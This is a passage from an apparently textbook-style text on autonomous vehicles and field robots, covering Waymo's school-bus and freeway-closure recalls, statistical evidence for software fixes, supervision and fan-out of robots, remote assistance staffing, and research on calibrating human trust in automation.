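Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a regression. Its cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes judged that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

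A differential search comparing this release with the previous one might have found the fault before it appeared on the road. The simulator would have needed to include stopped school buses, and the search would have needed to count passing one as a failure. A search for collisions alone would probably have missed the fault, because none of the real violations that Waymo linked to it caused a collision.

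The violations could still be alarming. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that stopped at a side street on 22 September, then drove around the front of a bus, close to students getting off. It continued along the other side, past the extended stop arm.

Waymo's engineers noticed in October that violations were rising and wrote a fix. On 30 October, the company decided to release it outside the normal schedule. It validated the software and updated the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November, then filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that the cars now did better than human drivers in this area.

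The violations continued. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin school district counted five between 5 and 20 November. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update, but that cannot explain later cases. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes a 19 December video in which a Waymo car seems to slow down without stopping while an adult and a child cross in front of it.

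Austin's total number of violations rose from 19 on 20 November to 24 by mid-January. The increase works out to about one violation per school week, excluding Thanksgiving and the winter holidays, compared with about one and a half earlier in the school year. Waymo told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. Austin's counts are too small to confirm or refute this.

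At least one later violation had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

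The car had stopped correctly and moved only after a person gave the wrong answer, so this wasn't the fault that Waymo had repaired. But the car still illegally passed a bus that students were boarding. Engineers should therefore keep one count of failures from the original cause, to check the software change, and another of all illegal passes, to check whether the cars now meet the safety requirement.

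### Most incidents came after the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and investigate what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency gives no total and has not reached a finding.

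Without a total, it is hard to tell from "most" whether the repair helped. The rollout ended eight weeks after the first known incident, but the query came nearly a year after the rollout. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the first eight weeks and 30 in the next 36 school weeks. Most would have come after the repair, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by two thirds. If the growing fleet was meeting more buses, the rate per bus encountered would have fallen further. Even so, 30 incidents after the repair would mean the cars still had a problem.

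### What a quiet period shows

Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026. There are about 31 weeks from the end of March to early November, but schools close for ten or eleven of them in summer, so the cars could regularly meet school buses for about 20 weeks.

A citation also requires someone to record the violation and the police to act on it. When Waymo filed its recall, it knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. The first incident that Waymo traced to the fault led to no citation, and the company found it through its own monitoring. Austin has cameras on all 519 buses, but a district without them would probably miss many violations. The company's statement could therefore be true even if some of its vehicles have passed school buses illegally since March.

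Even perfect records leave some uncertainty, which engineers can estimate with the *rule of three*. If each encounter with a stopped bus ends in a violation with probability *p*, and the encounters are independent, the chance of *n* clean encounters in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
*p* ≈ 3/*n*

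The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, which holds when *p* is small. After *n* encounters without a violation, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3/*n*.

Education Week (2026) quotes Peña as saying that Waymo's cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". Suppose the number is 3,000. One week without a violation would then put the upper limit on the violation rate at one in 1,000 encounters, or three a week, so it would be almost no evidence that a repair had fixed a fault that caused one or two a week. Twenty weeks without a violation would lower the limit to one in 20,000, or about one violation every seven weeks.

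Missing records weaken this conclusion. If only a quarter of violations lead to a citation, 20 weeks without one put the upper limit on the violation rate at one in 5,000, or about three violations every five weeks. That is still lower than the rate Austin alone recorded in the winter, so the lack of citations is reasonable evidence that the cars have improved. But it doesn't show that the November 2025 fix was responsible, because Waymo may have made other changes since then. The company could settle much of this by publishing how many stopped buses its cars met and how many they passed.

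By the same rule, a short test on private ground cannot prove that such a repair works. In December 2025, Austin's school district lent Waymo seven buses for four hours of tests with two cars. Even if those cars had met a stopped bus 100 times and stopped every time, the violation rate could still have been 3%. At 3,000 encounters a week, that would mean 90 violations a week. Such tests are more useful for learning how the software responds to different arrangements of lights and stop arms.

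### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo also had to repair the same kind of freeway failure more than once. According to its report to NHTSA, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on the same day. The company restricted freeway driving until it improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

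The recall that followed in June covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave these zones more priority over other hazards, and slowed cars that might already be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

Eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Waymo updated the software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

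California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department cited incidents that recurred despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November, it filed a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles, while the permanent remedy was still in development.

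At first sight, the update of 6 November seems to have made the cars worse. Eight incidents in 37 days is a rate of 0.22 per day, which predicts 0.65 incidents in three days. If incidents are independent, the Poisson formula used earlier for the Munich van gives the probability of three or more:

P(*N* ≥ 3) = 1 − e^(−0.65) (1 + 0.65 + 0.65²/2) ≈ 0.03

The incidents were clearly not independent, so the 3% probability is weaker evidence that the rate had risen than it would normally be. Waymo's cars run similar software and often drive the same routes, so if one car misreads a row of cones, the next is likely to misread it too. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three cars also entered roadworks on Route 101 on 5 November. If incidents were independent and averaged 0.22 per day, a day with three or more would occur about once in two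 years. Waymo had two such days within a week, in addition to the days in April and May with five and seven.

Counting closures makes more sense than counting cars. The three cars on Route 101 were apparently among the first eight incidents, so those eight came from at most six closures. At a rate of six in 37 days, the expected number in three days is 0.49, and the chance of at least one is about 39%. If the cars on 9 November also shared a closure, that day's events are unsurprising for an update that had no effect. They are also compatible with a modest improvement, but they show that the update did not solve the problem.

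By the rule of three, a quiet period after such an update is convincing only if the old rate would have produced about three events during it. At six closures in 37 days, that means waiting 18 to 19 days. This assumes that the cars pass as many closed lanes as before, but roadworks vary from week to week. Counting the closures that the cars approached would measure exposure better than counting days.

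### A good overall record with a specific defect

Waymo still reports a much lower crash rate than that of human drivers. The most recent figure, which Rivers repeats from a company announcement in September 2026, is 95% fewer serious crashes. Waymo produces the figure itself by comparing its cars' crash rate with a benchmark for human drivers:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes per mile / human crashes per mile)

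The result depends on the benchmark, which should cover similar streets and count crashes of the same severity. But even if the benchmark crash rate were twice the true rate for human drivers, the reduction would still be 90%.

Some outside evidence supports the company. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) gives an earlier Waymo figure of 91% fewer serious-injury crashes in the cities where it operates. NPR adds that the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI did separate analyses and agreed that the cars are safer than human drivers.

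The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled in a year as the fleet grew, which is consistent with a falling rate if the cars' mileage more than tripled. Comparing Waymo's crash rate with its own earlier rate requires no benchmark for human drivers, but it cannot show how the cars compare with them.

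A good crash record doesn't show that Waymo has repaired a particular defect. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over a certain distance and Waymo's cars have five. If driving into roadworks causes one more, a road worker might die, but the reduction would fall only from 95% to 94%, which hardly anyone would notice.

Waymo reports no collisions from the closed-lane incidents in October and November or from the school bus fault, so these failures have not affected the crash statistics so far. The lack of collisions is weak evidence that the failures are harmless. The rule of three is slightly inaccurate for only 11 closed-lane incidents, so the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/11), is used here. It gives an upper limit of 24% for the chance of a collision in each incident. The real uncertainty is larger because several cars entered the same closures.

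Waymo's cars may also illegally pass fewer stopped school buses than human drivers would in the same situations. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all vehicles, and five other vehicles passed the bus in the 12 January incident. A fair comparison would require knowing how many stopped buses each group met. Even if human drivers do worse, that doesn't make a software fault acceptable, especially when the company can correct it in thousands of cars at once.

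The right evidence depends on the decision. A city deciding whether to admit driverless taxis has good reason to look at their overall crash rate. California's DMV is making a narrower decision about freeways, and has asked Waymo to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. A crash rate averaged over millions of miles of ordinary streets cannot show whether they can do this.

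## Supervising machines that sometimes need help

A machine can fail again while engineers are still checking a repair, so a person has to be ready to step in. How well this works depends on what the person can see, how quickly they have to act and how many machines they look after.

### Four supervisory jobs

| Role | What the person sees | Time to act | If they do not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver in a test car | The road and the car's behaviour | Sometimes a second or two | The car may crash |
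| Remote assistant, who advises | Views from the car's outside cameras and a question from its software | Seconds, usually with the car stopped or moving slowly | The car resolves the question itself, waits or pulls over |
| Remote driver, who steers | Camera views that arrive with a delay | A fraction of a second while the car is moving | The car has to stop by itself |
| Farmer with several robots | Alarms, and any robots within sight | Minutes | The robot stands idle |

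A remote assistant waits for a request, unlike a safety driver, who has to notice mistakes unprompted. Aurora (2026), a driverless truck company, told US Senator Edward Markey in a letter that its remote staff can only give information or advice. If nobody answers a request, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

Remote driving is rarer. According to Tesla's letter to Markey, staff can take direct control of a robotaxi only as a last resort, when it is stopped or nearly stopped, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo's letter describes a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, which the company had used only in training by February 2026. Low speeds make sense because video always reaches the remote driver slightly late. With a delay of 300 milliseconds, a car at 10 mph moves 1.3 m before the driver sees where it was.

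### Why watching a reliable system is hard

People are poor at watching for rare events. In an experiment from the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer tick around a blank clock face for two hours and report the few times it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour.

Better software makes a safety driver's job more like this experiment. At 30 km/h, the safety driver in the Munich van would have faced a disengagement about every 16 minutes. At the rate Waymo reported in California a decade ago, the wait at the same speed would be over 120 hours, or three weeks of full-time work. With waits that long, the driver gets little practice at taking over and has little reason to expect a failure on any given day.

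On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an established test route. Its software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

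The operator was looking down towards a mobile phone on the centre console until about one second before the impact. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, so understanding the scene and starting to react took nearly all of that second.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this. At its approach speed of 45 mph, the car would cover about 110 m in 5.6 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 60 m to stop.

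The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for failing to guard against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Uber had designed its software not to brake hard when a collision was imminent, and relied on the operator to intervene. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking. These choices left the operator's attention as the last protection, on a repetitive route where it was likely to lapse. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's systems available again during automated driving.

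### How many robots one person can serve

On a farm, a person who has to watch one robot all day saves no labour. Researchers estimate how many robots one person can serve with a measure called *fan-out*:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich, defines *neglect time* as how long a robot works acceptably without attention. *Interaction time* is how long the person needs to get it working again. The 1 stands for the robot the person is helping.

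PAAD's streaming test provides numbers for this formula. Suppose the robot drives at 0.6 m per second, every alarm and every missed failure stops it, and each stop takes 60 seconds of a person's time.

| | Ordinary field | Weeds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 750 m | 550 m |
| Driving time | 1,250 s | 917 s |
| Stops | 4 | 16 |
| Driving time per stop | 313 s | 57 s |
| Fan-out | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Fan-out without the false alarms | 7.9 | 2.9 |

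One person could therefore manage about six robots in the ordinary field and two in the weeds. Half of the stops in the weeds are false alarms. In *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out that the usual measure leaves out false alarms. A designer who counted only real failures would expect one person to manage nearly three robots in the weeds.

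Without a failure predictor, the robot would stop only eight times in the weeds, but freeing a robot that has already driven into the stalks probably takes longer than answering a warning. If a warning takes 60 seconds and a rescue takes *r* seconds, the person spends 15 × 60 + *r* seconds with PAAD and 8*r* seconds without it. PAAD saves the person time if a rescue takes more than about 129 seconds, assuming that its warnings prevent the failures.

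A high fan-out does not always mean more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time. If the robots in the ordinary field drove at half the speed, with the same number of stops per metre, the fan-out would rise from 6.2 to 11.4, but each robot would cover half the distance in the same driving time.

### Why queues lower the number

The fan-out formula assumes that robots stop one after another, just as the person becomes free. In reality, two may stop together while at other times none needs help. A standard queueing model estimates the effect. Let ρ be the average help time divided by the average driving time between stops, here 60/312.5 = 0.192. If both times vary randomly with an exponential distribution, the probability that a person with *N* robots has nothing to do is:

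P₀ = 1 / Σ [*N*! / (*N* − *n*)!] ρⁿ, summed from *n* = 0 to *N*

The average number of robots moving is (1 − P₀)/ρ. For the ordinary field, this gives:

| Robots | Average number moving | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait before help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 59% | 37 s |
| 5 | 3.6 | 70% | 57 s |
| 6 | 4.1 | 79% | 82 s |

With perfect timing, five of the six robots would be moving on average, so queues lose almost one robot's work. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) corrects the fan-out formula by adding the waiting time to the interaction time. The corrected fan-out is only 3.2 with the 82-second wait for six robots and 4.2 with the 37-second wait for four, so four is a more realistic number than six. The paper also cites studies in which people performed significantly worse when busy more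 than 70% of the time. Staying under 70% makes five robots the limit even for someone who never overlooks an alarm.

People do overlook vehicles that need help. Cummings and Mitchell distinguish the time a vehicle waits in a queue from the time it waits because an overloaded or bored supervisor has not noticed the problem. They studied people who supervised four simulated military drones, replanning routes and approving weapon use. Including all the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by up to 67%, and unnoticed problems accounted for the largest part of that drop. Even in a highly automated version of the task, where queues should have been short, unnoticed problems lowered it by 36%.

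A farm robot can reduce these delays by making its alarm hard to miss and repeating it until someone responds. But if half of the alarms are false, making them louder may only lead the person to ignore them sooner.

### Levels of autonomy for field robots

In July 2020, the HCA Lab introduced a scale that rates field robots by how much attention they need. No-Till Farmer's *Know What You Want When It Comes to Autonomy* describes the levels, which Driggs-Campbell developed with Girish Chowdhary and Chinmay Soman, the founders of the robot company EarthSense.

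| Level | The person's role | Typical or target time between interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays within sight of the robot | 5 minutes |
| 2 | Stays in the field and monitors one or two robots, with some time for other tasks | 1 hour |
| 3 | Oversees several robots, changes batteries and rescues stranded ones | Up to 8 hours |
| 4 | Can leave the field, and sometimes helps remotely | Up to 3 days |
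| 5 | Rarely steps in, because the robots learn from experience and from one another | More than 3 days |

*Increasing the Level of Autonomy for Agricultural Robots*, a presentation by Driggs-Campbell, Chowdhary and colleagues, adds a level 0 for robots that a person controls remotely the whole time.

By this measure, a robot that uses PAAD in the ordinary field, with a stop about every five minutes, would be at level 1. CropFollow's 485 m per intervention corresponds to about 13 minutes at the same speed, which is still well short of level 2. The scale is useful to a farmer because it measures the labour a robot needs rather than the sophistication of its software. But a robot can be at different levels in June and August, so a seller should state the crop and season with the level.

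The scale also differs sharply from the fan-out formula. If each robot needs one minute of help per hour, the formula gives a fan-out of 61 robots per person, while the scale gives only one or two. Walking time may explain part of the difference. If the person needs ten minutes to reach each robot, the fan-out falls to about 6.5, and having to monitor the robots between rescues lowers it further.

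### Walking between stranded robots

Remote control can't lift a fallen plant out of a robot's way, and cheap field robots often lack the bandwidth to send video. In *Traversing Supervisor Problem*, Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell (2022) therefore plan a route for a person who has to reach each robot on foot. The order of visits matters because walking to one robot changes the person's distance to all the others.

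They represent the farm as a network of points: the supervisor, each robot, and a control centre where the route ends. Visiting a stranded robot earns a reward *r*, the extra distance that the robot can expect to travel if it gets help. A robot that is running normally has a reward of zero. Walking between two points has a cost *c*, measured in time. The value of a route is:

Q = Σ e^(−λ*t*ₖ) [*r*ₖ(*t*ₖ) − μ*c*ₖ(*t*ₖ)]

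Here *t*ₖ is the time when the person reaches stop *k*, *r*ₖ is the reward there, and *c*ₖ is the cost of walking to the next stop. The number λ reduces the weight of later stops, and μ sets how heavily the person's time counts against the robots' progress. The best route includes every stranded robot if labour is very cheap, but if labour is expensive, it may skip a distant robot that would soon get stuck again.

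Finding the best route exactly is impractical because rewards and distances change while the person walks. The algorithm simplifies the problem in three steps:

1. Freeze the rewards and walking times at their current values.
2. Solve the *profitable tour problem*, a relative of the travelling salesman problem in which the route may skip stops. The best route has the largest total reward minus walking cost.
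3. Send the person towards the first robot on that route, then repeat the calculation at the next time step.

The planner also adds a penalty for walking from a robot that has covered more ground to one that has covered less. This encourages the person to help the slower robot first, which matters because the job ends only when the last robot finishes.

Ji and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error from freezing the values. The limit is loose in practice because a robot's reward jumps from zero to a positive number when it fails.

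The planner was tested on a simulated farm with five patterns of weeds. Each small patch of ground had its own probability of stopping a robot, up to 20% on the hardest setting. The table gives the average number of time steps until all the robots had finished and the person had returned.

| Rule for choosing the next robot | 6 robots, low reliability | 6 robots, high reliability | 9 robots, low reliability |
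|---|---|---|---|
| Highest immediate reward | 1,190 | 760 | 1,050 |
| Furthest from its destination | 1,010 | 666 | 987 |
| Closest to the person | 929 | 662 | 858 |
| Gittins index (reward weighed against walking time) | 967 | 660 | 849 |
| Planned route | 906 | 626 | 816 |

The planned route was faster than the best simple rule in every condition, but only by 2% to 5%. A farmer without the software would lose little time by walking to the nearest stranded robot. The planner also had the advantage of being given the probability of failure in every patch, which it would lack in a real field. Ji and colleagues suggest estimating these probabilities from the air, using weed density and terrain.

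The supervisor had almost no rest in these tests. With six robots, the person was away from the control centre 99% of the time at low reliability and 96% at high reliability. Increasing the fleet from four to nine robots on the same farm cut the completion time by only 22%, because all nine were waiting for the same person. Robots also waited longer for help under the planned route than under the rule of visiting the closest robot, which wasted battery power.

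As well as flashing a light, a stranded robot should send the route planner a short message with its position, its remaining route and the likely cause of the problem. This would need little bandwidth, and knowing the likely cause would help the person sent to the robot decide whether to bring a tool or just push it back into the row.

### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

Remote staff don't have to walk, so one person can serve many more machines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. Assistants respond to requests instead of watching particular cars. Each request goes to any free assistant with the right training, who usually deals with it in seconds. Sharing staff this way keeps waits short when requests are independent, but it didn't prevent the long queues during San Francisco's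 power cut, when many cars needed help at once.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their cars receive help. Waymo's staffing figures give a rough upper limit on how much help its cars receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Spread over 400,000 weekly rides, that is at most 1.8 minutes of assistance per ride, even if the staff spend all their time helping cars, and the average could be far lower.

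Waymo argues that a raw count of requests would be misleading because its software resolves most of them before anyone replies. This is a fair objection, but the company could publish how often an answer changes what a car does. Motional, another driverless taxi company, discloses a little more. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in early 2026. Motional attributes the drop to better software for changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. This suggests that engineers fixed a common cause of requests, though the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request became more common.

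Shift lengths and breaks vary too. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while Tesla's typically spend 7.5 hours at their screens, with two 15-minute breaks and a lunch break. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, requires a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. This rule seems sensible because attention declines during monitoring tasks, but none of the companies published error rates that would show whether it helps.

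Much of the political argument is about how far remote assistants are from the cars they help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that some of the company's assistants work in the Philippines. These workers make up about half of the total and hold Philippine rather than American driving licences. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, signals take an average of 250 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and Waymo's overseas staff, compared with 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States.

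The extra tenth of a second would matter for remote driving, but it matters much less when a stopped car is waiting several seconds for a person to read and answer a question. Unfamiliarity with American traffic rules is a more plausible risk. But the assistant who wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals was in Michigan, so moving every job to the United States would not have prevented that error.

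The companies assured Markey that their software rejects unsafe advice. This check can work when an assistant suggests a path, because the car's sensors can detect a cyclist in the way. It is much weaker when the software requests information it could not determine itself, such as whether a bus's lights are flashing, as in Austin.

In March 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced plans for a bill that would set standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, communication delays and reporting. Engineers could address the Austin error more directly by requiring two assistants to answer separately when a wrong "no" could endanger a child. The software would keep the car stopped unless both answer "no". This would take more staff time and hold up some traffic, but a car behind a possible school bus can usually wait a few more seconds.

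## How failures change trust, and how trust can be made accurate

Asking two remote assistants about a school bus is safer than asking one, but only if both look carefully. People tend to check a machine less when they trust it more, so good supervision depends partly on whether their trust matches what the machine can do.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow, such as leaving a robot unwatched. It depends on trust, but also on time, workload and effort. A farmer who distrusts a robot may still leave it unattended if it is a ten-minute walk away.

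Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the machine can do. *Overtrust* means expecting the machine to do more than it can, which can cause a crash. The American Automobile Association found that 22% of Americans expected driver-support systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without supervision, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. *Undertrust* means expecting the machine to do less than it can. A farmer who walks behind a robot all day, although it needs help only once, wastes the labour they bought the robot to save.

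Lee and See also describe the *resolution* of trust, which is how much trust changes when the machine's capability changes. In PAAD's streaming test, the crop robot failed far more often among weeds than in an ordinary field. If a farmer trusts it almost equally in both places, that trust has poor resolution. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A passenger could reasonably trust a taxi to brake for pedestrians and still doubt that it can interpret a row of traffic cones.

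Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing behaviour, and the two measures don't always match. In *Under pressure*, drivers in a simulated automated car experienced a silent failure and an explicit one. Their general trust scores did not differ significantly before and after the experiment. But after each failure, drivers who left the car in control reported more trust in the situation than those who took over. Whether drivers took over accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores, and the study had fewer than 40 drivers. Trust may have led drivers to leave the car in control, but those who did nothing might also have reported more trust afterwards to justify it.

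In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) found that trust and behaviour can also change at different speeds. Drivers in their study used a simulated car that let them do other things until they had to take over. After an automation failure, trust fell at once and took time to recover. Monitoring rose when the failure began and dropped as soon as it ended. A designer who estimated trust from how much drivers monitored the car would have concluded that trust recovered immediately.

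### How far trust falls

A common measure of effect size is *partial eta squared*, the share of the variation in ratings that one factor accounts for after setting aside the other factors. Anyone can calculate it from a published F statistic and its two degrees of freedom:

ηₚ² = F × df₁ / (F × df₁ + df₂)

In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), people watched driving videos in which the system had one of three levels of accuracy, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. In *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024), people took simulated drives with and without an automation error. The participant counts below are inferred from the degrees of freedom.

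| Factor | Task | People | Share of variation in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's accuracy | Driving videos | 42 | 0.78 |
| The researchers' attempt to set initial trust | Driving videos | 42 | 0.02 |
| An automation error | Simulated drives | About 64 | 0.18 |

The effect of accuracy is very large, probably because people saw all three levels within one session. A taxi passenger may take a hundred trips without noticing a failure, so the 0.18 from the simulator is a better guide to the effect of one error. The error also made drivers look at the road more often and at a game less often, which suggests they adjusted their behaviour as well as their opinions. However, judging by the published effect sizes, the eye-tracking analysis included only about 25 people.

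Researchers disagree about how much risk affects trust. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust* (2025) reports that errors reduced trust significantly and that perceived risk had a smaller effect. Ebinger and colleagues found lower trust, more takeovers and more monitoring when risk was high. But participants always did the high-risk drive second, so having already driven once could explain some of the difference.

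How much trust falls also depends on how severe the mistake is. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman and Kirsh (2024) gave 232 people simulated rides in a car that explained its decisions, sometimes wrongly. Wrong explanations made passengers less comfortable relying on the car and less confident in it, especially when the error was severe or the potential harm was high. Passengers also rated the car's driving as worse, although the driving was identical.

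Kaufman and Kirsh found that the difficulty of the driving also changed the effect of an error. A mistake in a scene that looks easy probably damages trust more, since passengers can see what they would have done. For example, nearly everyone knows to stop for a school bus, but few passengers could judge whether a taxi chose the best gap in dense traffic. The type of failure matters too. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews earlier work and notes that logic failures often damage trust more than other kinds. *Information vs situation* cites a driving simulator study in which missing alarms affected trust significantly but the weather did not.

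*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tracks trust in a robot through a success and a staged failure. Average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a successful delivery, then fell to 57.0 after a failure, so the failure removed more trust (19.5 points) than the success had added (11.2). In a second task, gathering information, trust fell from 74.2 after success to 54.1 after failure. After one failure, 90% of participants were willing to try the robot again, but only 63% were after two.

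Whether trust recovers after a failure seems to depend on whether the robot keeps failing. Ebinger and colleagues found that trust recovered fully after one failure. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot failed repeatedly and no repair strategy brought trust back to its original level. The two results are compatible, because frequent failures leave little time for trust to recover between them. If a crop robot keeps stopping among weeds, the farmer's trust may never fully recover.

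### Apologies, promises and proof

In the delivery experiment, people felt better about the interaction after the robot apologised, but their belief in its reliability recovered only partly. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) describes the evidence on apologies, denials and promises as mixed, and suggests that people may respond differently depending on whether they think a robot can have emotions or intentions.

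Experiments conflict on whether a robot should take the blame for a failure. *When Robots Say No* cites a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which blaming external factors restored trust best. *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* cites Kim et al., who found that an apology accepting the blame worked better when the robot failed through lack of competence. In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, an experiment on AI doctors, trust repair averaged 3.99 when the AI accepted the blame and 3.77 when it did not. But this difference accounts for less than 1% of the variation in trust repair among about 500 people, so the wording of the apology probably matters far less than whether the machine works.

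Blame should depend on what actually caused the failure. In its report on the Mountain View collision, Waymo blamed the other driver, although its own prototype had contributed by creeping. If such an account restores trust, people will trust the car too much at junctions.

Promises are riskier than apologies. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites experiments in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after simpler attempts to repair trust. Denial was sometimes worse than saying nothing, and apologies, explanations and promises all became less effective as failures accumulated. A software recall is a kind of promise, and Reuters reported that most of the school bus incidents federal regulators had identified came after Waymo's fix. Education Week describes a school district that urged its bus drivers to take extra care when they saw a Waymo near a scheduled stop.

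People can check some repairs for themselves. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) compares several messages after a robot's mistake. In one, the robot apologises and promises not to repeat the mistake. In another, it explains that a smudge on its cameras confused the system and that a staff member has cleaned the lens. The second message gives a cause and a remedy, so people can look at the lens and see whether the next deliveries arrive. In the experiment with facial expressions, older participants responded better to explanations and evidence of the robot's work, while younger ones reacted more strongly to the expressions.

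### Designing for accuracy

In most of these experiments, a repair counts as successful if trust goes up. But higher trust is the wrong result if the robot is about to fail again. To make trust accurate, a design should lower it when the machine is likely to fail and raise it when the machine is likely to succeed.

One way to make trust accurate is to show the machine's confidence. The probabilities have to be calibrated first, which PAAD's probably are not. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, also point out that a light that turns green above 50% and red below it will flicker with tiny fluctuations near 50%. They suggest *hysteresis*, which means using separate thresholds for switching in each direction. For example, the light could turn red below 40% and green again only above 60%.

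The machine can also warn people of its limits before it reaches them. A farmer could get a map of the field showing where the robot is likely to stop often, such as among weeds. The farmer would then know where to stand, and would have less reason to distrust the robot elsewhere when it stops in the weeds. Larwood and colleagues recommend a warning at the edge of the operating domain, or a safety margin around it, but acknowledge that this edge can be hard to detect, as it was for Waymo during the Atlanta floods.

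When a machine stops, an explanation can help a person decide how to respond. "Leaf over the camera" might mean that a farmer can wait, while "wheel stuck" means the farmer has to walk out to the machine. Engineers should generate the message from the same signals that triggered the stop. If a separate program guesses the reason, the message may be plausible but wrong, and Kaufman and Kirsh's results suggest that passengers will then think less of the driving as well.

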